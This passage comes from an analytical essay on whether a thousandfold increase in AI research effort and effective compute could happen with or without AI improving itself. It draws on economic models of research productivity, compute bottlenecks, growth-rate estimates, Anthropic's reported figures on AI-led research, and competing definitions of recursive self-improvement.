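In the 2017 working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues calculated the factor of 18 by dividing semiconductor firms' research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, so unlike a headcount, it includes equipment and gives less weight to less talented staff. Other ways of counting the industry's spending gave factors between 8 and 26. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern across the US economy, where research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had not risen. Research productivity may have fallen even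 more steeply in medicine. Thorstad cites a fall in the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to treating every doubling as the same amount of progress. After 25 doublings, a chip is about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling adds millions of times as many transistors as the first did. Unsurprisingly, this takes more people. Bloom and colleagues partly agree, writing that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The choice of unit affects whether it is fair to call the researchers "less productive", but not how much research the next doubling needs.

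The working paper estimates $\beta$ for several fields. The table uses them to show how much research a field needs to keep growing at the same rate after $A$ has doubled. The last column gives the total improvement a field could make with a thousand times the research effort before its growth slowed to the old rate.

| Field | $\beta$ | Research needed after $A$ doubles | Improvement before growth is back to the old rate |
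|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 0.2 | 1.15 times as much | $10^{15}$ times |
| US economy | 3.4 | 11 times as much | 7.6 times |
| Corn yields | 4.5 to 7.2 | 23 to 147 times as much | 2.6 to 4.6 times |

These calculations are only illustrations. The first row is physically absurd because the equation has no term for the size of an atom. The last column doesn't depend on $\lambda$, because the estimates of $\beta$ assume $\lambda$ is 1 and a lower $\lambda$ would reduce them in the same proportion.

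For the US economy, $A$ is the output from a given amount of labour and equipment, which grows about 1.5% a year. A permanent thousandfold increase in research would multiply $A$ by 7.6 in about 20 years if $\lambda$ is 1, or 38 years if $\lambda$ is 0.5. At the ordinary rate, the same increase would take about 135 years. A 7.6-fold increase would be an extraordinary economic change, but far less than a thousandfold improvement in results.

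Genewein and colleagues reply that AI could supply an 18-fold increase in researchers in a little over a year, at their estimate of tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. If chips and spending grew but efficiency didn't, it would take a little over two years. The same increase in human chip researchers took more than four decades. They consider it a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands of artificial researchers would have a negligible effect on progress.

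This is a good reply to the claim that rising research costs must stop progress. It applies better to drugs and crops than to AI chips, because a ban on self-improvement would stop the copies from designing the chips they run on. Genewein and colleagues also limit their reply to the thinking part of research. Artificial researchers would still have to run experiments and collect data.

### What thinking cannot hurry

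In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei suggested discussing the rest of the work in terms of the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon. Economists similarly speak of the marginal return to labour or land, which is the extra output from one more unit when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from hiring more pilots.

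The first of his limiting factors is the speed of the outside world. Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments can take months, and some human trials take decades because the outcome they measure takes that long to appear. Scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. Manufacturing has similar delays, since a factory has to be built before it can make a better chip or instrument.

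More researchers can sometimes shorten the wait by planning for every outcome. Suppose a project needs ten experiments in a row, each lasting a month and having two possible results that determine what to try next. A laboratory that ran every possible branch at once would finish in one month rather than ten, but it would have to run 1,023 experiments. A thousand copies could design them all, but someone would still have to provide about a hundred times the equipment and materials, and many projects branch in too many ways for this to work.

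Thinking also can't replace missing data. Amodei points out that particle physicists already have many ingenious theories, but too little data from accelerators to choose between them. Some systems are unpredictable even with good data, because small measurement errors grow. If an error doubles every day, measurements a thousand times as precise extend a forecast by only ten days. Laws and customs, such as clinical trial rules and people's reluctance to change their habits, add further delays.

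Amodei still expects that intelligence will make it possible to get around many of these limits over time, for instance through laboratory tests that replace experiments on live animals. He thinks roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that more talented and creative researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. One of his examples is CRISPR, a method of editing genes, which was held up by the lack of an idea rather than by slow experiments. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing.

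The example supports high returns to talent more clearly than high returns to copying. Amodei's hypothetical AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He also notes that a small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which he takes as a sign of skill. If he is right, a million copies of an ordinary mind might still overlook a discovery like CRISPR for 25 years.

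### Putting a number on the returns

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turned Amodei's phrase into a mathematical model. Research consists of many tasks that all contribute to the result. Machines do a share $\gamma$ of them, and people do the rest. Let $C$ be how many times as much work a dollar buys from the machines, on the tasks they do, as from people. Compared with $C = 1$, a fixed research budget then produces progress faster by a factor of

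$$\left[\gamma\, C^{-a} + (1-\gamma)\right]^{-1/a}.$$

The number $a$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the bottlenecks. At $a = 1$, extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. The table gives the speed-up when machines are a thousand times as cost-effective as people.

| Share of tasks machines do | Strongest bottlenecks ($a = 1$) | Weaker bottlenecks ($a = 0.5$) |
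|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 61 times |
| 99% | 91 times | 586 times |
| 100% | 1,000 times | 1,000 times |

Machines a thousand times as good at half the tasks would speed up research far less than machines that can do nearly all of them. Each further improvement in the machines also helps less. With 90% of tasks automated and the weaker bottlenecks, making the machines twice as good would speed up progress by only about another 14%.

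A human-level AI could do almost every task that requires only thinking, so $\gamma$ might be close to 1 in mathematics. It would be much lower in fields where research depends on people handling materials or treating patients. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* notes that much research may need technical equipment and laboratories as well as researchers. It estimates that private research accounts for only about 10% of productivity growth, compared with 50% for investment in more equipment and other capital. Copies that did ordinary work might therefore contribute more than copies that did research.

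### Slow corporations

The copies in this question can't do AI research, but the most careful arguments about the value of extra thinking when experimental resources stay fixed come from that field. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) asks readers to compare three imaginary companies with the same total computation.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
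|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median of a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company after rapid hiring | World's 100 best |
| Computation, in years of H100 use | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp represents AI researchers who work at 50 times human speed, so they do 50 years of work in one calendar year. SlowCorp reverses the comparison by giving 800 average employees one week, while NormalCorp has 4,000 employees and a year. Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less, even with equal computation. Greenblatt guessed that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of its year or less. He argued that if losing so much labour slows research at least tenfold, gaining so much should speed it up by a similar factor. His best guess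 for AutomatedCorp was a speedup of about 20 times.

AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as many researcher-years as NormalCorp, as well as better researchers. Although the thought experiment is an argument for rapid progress, in it a more than thousandfold increase in thinking produces only a twentyfold increase in results. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a similar illustrative figure, a factor of 50, for researchers who think a thousand times as fast.

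The reasoning assumes that gains mirror losses, but often they don't. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water will grow much less wheat, but a hundred times the usual water won't help much. Companies also choose staff and computers that suit each other, so a large change in either direction may leave the two badly balanced. Greenblatt replied that AI research had already gone through a more than ten-million-fold increase in computation since 2012, so today's balance wasn't special. He also imagined aliens 50 times slower than people. To them, a human company would look like AutomatedCorp, and they might doubt that its extra speed would be useful.

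In the comments on *Slow corporations*, a reader objected that researchers may need experiments close to the size of the largest models. The total amount of computation has grown enormously, but each such experiment also needs much more of it, so the number a company can run may not have grown at all. Greenblatt suggested that automated researchers could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments near its size. The reader agreed that this might work, but doubted that any number of experiments on very small models would have led to discoveries such as reasoning models.

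### Whether computation limits research

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to settle the factual part of this disagreement with data. In their model, research effort depends on cognitive labour and research computation, and the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one can replace the other. If $\sigma$ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of computation, but if it is below 1, a fixed supply of computation caps research effort, however many researchers a company adds.

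Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When computation became cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought much more of it per employee. This gave an estimate of 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace computation. The estimate fell to −0.10 when they replaced raw computation with the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

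If labour and computation have equal weight in the model and labour alone increases a thousandfold, research effort rises about 330-fold when the elasticity of substitution is 2.58. It almost doubles when the elasticity is 0.5, and doesn't rise at all when it is zero.

The data are too thin to choose between the two models. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always spent a third as much computation on research as on training. They warn that this could badly distort the second estimate, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats experimental computation, human labour, data and the computation used to run and train models as possible bottlenecks. A company that removed one of these could then run into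 another.

### Evidence from today's systems

AI systems already contribute to AI research. Whitfill and Wu mention that DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found algorithms that cut the time needed to train language models by 1%. Anthropic staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, but the company's benchmark scores were rising only about 1.9 times as fast as before.

These figures can't measure what a human-level AI would do. Part of the gap at Anthropic may exist because people still have to do the parts of research that AI doesn't help with. A human-level AI could do much of that work too, so the gap may exaggerate the bottlenecks it would face.

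The figures could also be too encouraging. The people who reported these gains work at a leading AI company and may supply research judgment that the AI lacks. An AI at the level of an ordinary person might not have that judgment either, since most people couldn't produce a publishable result in machine learning.

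## Whether a thousandfold growth can happen without AI improving AI

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows each year by a factor of 1.5 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from higher spending and 3 from more efficient algorithms. If the factors that keep growing multiply to $g$ each year, a thousandfold increase takes

$$t = \frac{\ln 1000}{\ln g} \text{ years.}$$

The last column of the table gives the increase in yearly hardware spending over that time.

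| What keeps growing | Yearly growth | Years to a thousandfold | Increase in spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware per dollar | 1.5 times | 17 | None |
| Hardware and spending | 3.75 times | 5.2 | 120 times |
| Hardware and efficiency | 4.5 times | 4.6 | None |
| All three | 11.25 times | 2.9 | 14 times |

People could in principle achieve any of these without AI's help, but the table measures computation, not intelligence. An estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues, implies that a thousandfold increase in effective compute raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 45 points. Only differences between scores are meaningful on that index, so no number of points amounts to "a thousand times as intelligent".

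### How certain the growth rates are

The hardware figure is probably the most reliable, since computing power per dollar has grown at about that rate for six decades. Hardware and spending together should multiply the stock of chips by 3.75 each year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a slightly lower estimate of 3.3 for the world's AI chips. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would take 5.8 years instead of 5.2.

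Estimates of algorithmic progress differ much more. For pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, one study found that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year. Another found a factor of 1.5 for small models and 2.5 for the largest. Estimates for the whole development process include factors of 3.5 and 10. If the stock of chips grows 3.3 times a year, a thousandfold increase in effective compute takes a little over four years at the lowest of these rates and two years at the highest.

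The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen even faster. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that it falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and by an average factor of 13 across several benchmarks. These figures partly reflect price competition, and a buyer can often get the same score from a newer, smaller model. An owner who must keep the same model would benefit less. For example, if software uses half of a chip's capacity, better software can at most double the chip's output.

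### How long spending can grow

Suppose the world starts by spending $500 billion a year on AI hardware. Without efficiency gains, a thousandfold increase would require yearly spending to reach about $60 trillion, roughly half of the world's present economic output. With efficiency gains, it would require about $7 trillion. The starting sum is only an illustration, but even half as much would lead to $30 trillion without efficiency gains.

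AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts of electricity in January 2026. If the energy efficiency of chips improved as fast as their price, power use would rise in proportion to spending. It would reach about 1,200 gigawatts without better algorithms, a third of the electricity the world now generates. Better algorithms would reduce that to about 140 gigawatts, which is far more plausible. Scaling a thousandfold within a few years therefore depends heavily on algorithmic research, whether people or AI do it.

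AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investors still provide most of the money these companies spend. If investors lose confidence, spending could therefore stop growing long before it reaches any physical limit. Local opposition is another obstacle. It led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and cancelled projects over the last three years were worth $85 billion.

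The Decoder reported that Anthropic has considered a future in which shortages of energy and chips slow AI progress, but thinks it unlikely because it has seen no slowdown so far. The lack of a slowdown so far is weak evidence about what would happen at 100 times the present spending. In another Anthropic scenario, efficiency keeps improving while people stay in charge, and a company of 100 people can do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. The larger figure would be a thousandfold increase in work per person.

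AI could also help pay for its own expansion. If AI workers earn more than they cost, their owner can buy more chips, train a larger model and earn still more. Cunningham and colleagues call this an economic feedback loop, and it would work even if no AI did research on AI. For the loop to accelerate by itself, a 1% increase in computing power would have to raise income by more than 1%. Extra copies alone probably wouldn't achieve this, because they would compete for the same jobs and each would earn less, but a larger and more capable model might.

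If spending levels off, cheaper hardware and better algorithms would still cut the cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year, by Genewein and colleagues' estimate. But this assumes that algorithms keep improving when the largest computers stop growing, and many past improvements have worked best at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case. Let $T$ be training compute, $A$ algorithmic efficiency and $C$ the resulting ability, with

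$$C = \min(A, T)\cdot T.$$

If a developer keeps $T$ at 100 while researchers raise $A$ from 10 to 100, ability rises from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising $A$ to 1,000 then has no effect until the developer gets a larger computer. Real algorithms are unlikely to have such a sharp limit. Researchers may also have concentrated on methods for large computers because they expected to have such computers, and they might find other methods if computers stopped growing.

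### Whether people could find the efficiency gains

The estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year dates from 2024, before AI agents did much of the programming. People therefore seem able to make progress at that rate, but research was also growing rapidly at the time. Staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold each year, and the companies also had far more computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues assume that total research effort tripled each year too.

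Companies can't triple their staff every year for long. One that started with 5,000 researchers would need 135,000 after three years. Suppose instead that staff grows by 20% a year, computing power for experiments grows 3.3-fold a year, and each accounts for half of research spending. Research effort then grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.2 \times 3.3}$, or about 2, each year. If efficiency keeps growing as fast as research effort, it also doubles each year, and effective compute grows a thousandfold in about 3.7 years, only slightly longer than the 3 years it would take if efficiency tripled each year.

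The loss is much larger if spending on hardware stops growing too. Computing power for experiments would then grow by a factor of only 1.5 a year, and research effort by about 1.3. Effective compute would roughly double each year, so a thousandfold increase would take about ten years. This calculation only illustrates how the factors depend on one another, but it suggests that people could produce a thousandfold increase on their own with enough money and time.

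Some of the past gains may have depended on AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Developers now use AI to produce much of that data. If Millidge is right, a strict ban on self-improvement would also require people to write the training tasks and check the answers themselves, which would make progress slower and more expensive.

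### How much of AI research AI already does

Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026. The main constraint is now the time people need to review that code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Anthropic also uses a scale from Epoch AI to rate how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI chooses and completes the work without a person. At AL4, the AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI led or closely collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any part that Anthropic measured. The Business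 Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's main internal platform.

Anthropic reported these figures about itself, using internal records such as messages between employees. It said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to let independent evaluators examine its systems and data. Until they do, the rise from less than 1% to 26% is better evidence of a rapid change than of the exact amount of work Claude does.

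The share of work that AI leads is also a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). By that estimate, the company's research would still have gone more than half as fast without AI.

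### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI contributes enough to accelerate progress without more people or computing power. In their model, tripling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 7 points. Research effort must then roughly triple to keep efficiency growing at the same pace. The better model can provide that increase by itself only if each extra point on the index raises research effort by about 15%.

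They estimate the actual figure at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was still unclear. Anthropic staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, a 7-point improvement doesn't quite double research effort, so progress would slow unless the company also added people or chips.

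Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation and think the staff estimate is probably too high. But the effect per point seems to be increasing. In the later METR investigation, Anthropic staff said AI made them about 12 times as productive. If the model they used scored 18 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that would be about 15% per point, right at the threshold. The staff figure may again be too high, and making engineers more productive doesn't increase every input to research. Still, the loop may soon be able to sustain itself.

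Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, predicts in *Lossy self-improvement* that AI will become central to AI development but that progress will look closer to linear than exponential. He expects more friction than enthusiasts do, arguing that adding agents and computation to a problem also adds repetition and wasted work. The slow code review at Anthropic is an example of such friction, though better AI reviewers might reduce it.

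### What counts as self-improvement

Whether self-improvement is already under way depends on the definition. In a note about the economics paper, METR (2026) found that some people use the term "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from a model's abilities to the next model. Lambert uses it only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic use it only for AI that improves itself fully autonomously.

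*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, uses one of the broadest definitions of self-improvement. It includes cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fade. Under this definition, self-improvement is clearly happening. Improvements in hardware may also involve it, because engineers already use AI to help design chips. To avoid self-improvement in this sense, companies would have to stop using AI for a large part of their programming, and chip designers might have to stop using it too.

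Other definitions require evidence of a lasting effect. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) requires a chain of systems in which each helps build the next, and each new system can achieve a similar gain with less effort or a bigger gain from the same resources. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also treats greater AI participation as insufficient, because a better component does not necessarily make the whole system better at research. Claude's 26% share would not meet either definition.

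The wide sense that Genewein and colleagues describe also covers shared knowledge and specialisation among copies, neither of which changes the AI's design. To show the value of specialisation, they point out that Albert Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had spent his days farming, even with every scientific text he needed. Today's AI groups seem to gain more from working in parallel than from specialisation, so it is unclear how important specialisation will be.

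These wide definitions of self-improvement matter most for the collective route to superintelligence. If sharing notes and dividing work count as self-improvement, a ban on it would leave a thousand copies working separately. Their owner would get more work done but have little prospect of a superintelligent group. Under a narrower definition that covers only changes to the next model's design or weights, the copies could cooperate freely, and whether they could become superintelligent as a group remains an open question.

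### Self-improvement may be unnecessary and still happen

Even if people could achieve a thousandfold increase without self-improvement, given enough money, chips and human researchers, that isn't evidence that AI companies will choose to do without it. A company that could reach the increase in four years with only human researchers would still have a reason to use AI for the research if doing so could save it a year.

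The potential gain is easiest to see in the economists' research equation, where the growth rate is proportional to $S^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$. Here $S$ is the number of AI researchers and $A$ is algorithmic efficiency. If people do the research and their number is fixed, growth slows as $A$ rises, because ideas get harder to find. But if AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, every gain in efficiency lets the same chips run more researchers. $S$ is then proportional to $A$, so the growth rate is proportional to

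$$A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

Growth speeds up if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$ and slows down if it is smaller. If efficiency and research effort have grown at the same rate, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, $\lambda$ equals $\beta$ and growth is exponential. A small error in that estimate could mean that growth speeds up or slows down instead. The calculation also ignores any shortage of computing power for experiments.

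*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this process a "labour explosion" because the copies become more numerous but not smarter. Self-improvement, like scaling, could therefore produce a thousand times as much work without producing a mind smarter than any person's.

The same paper argues that such growth is unlikely to reach infinity in a finite time. In a simple model based on Solomonoff's work, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on, so that speed becomes infinite after four years. This requires the time for each round to shrink toward zero. Real developers have to train models, run tests and build chip factories, and if each round takes at least a month, at most 12 can happen in a year. Growth could still be faster than exponential, but it would remain finite.

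Forecasters have generally thought a large acceleration possible but unlikely. In a METR study by Cunningham and colleagues, published in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth of effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029, while forecasters with strong records gave it 8%. Those estimates came before most of the rise in AI-led research. In May 2026, Jack Clark estimated a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. If growth did become three times as fast, the thousandfold increase would take about one year instead of about three at present rates.
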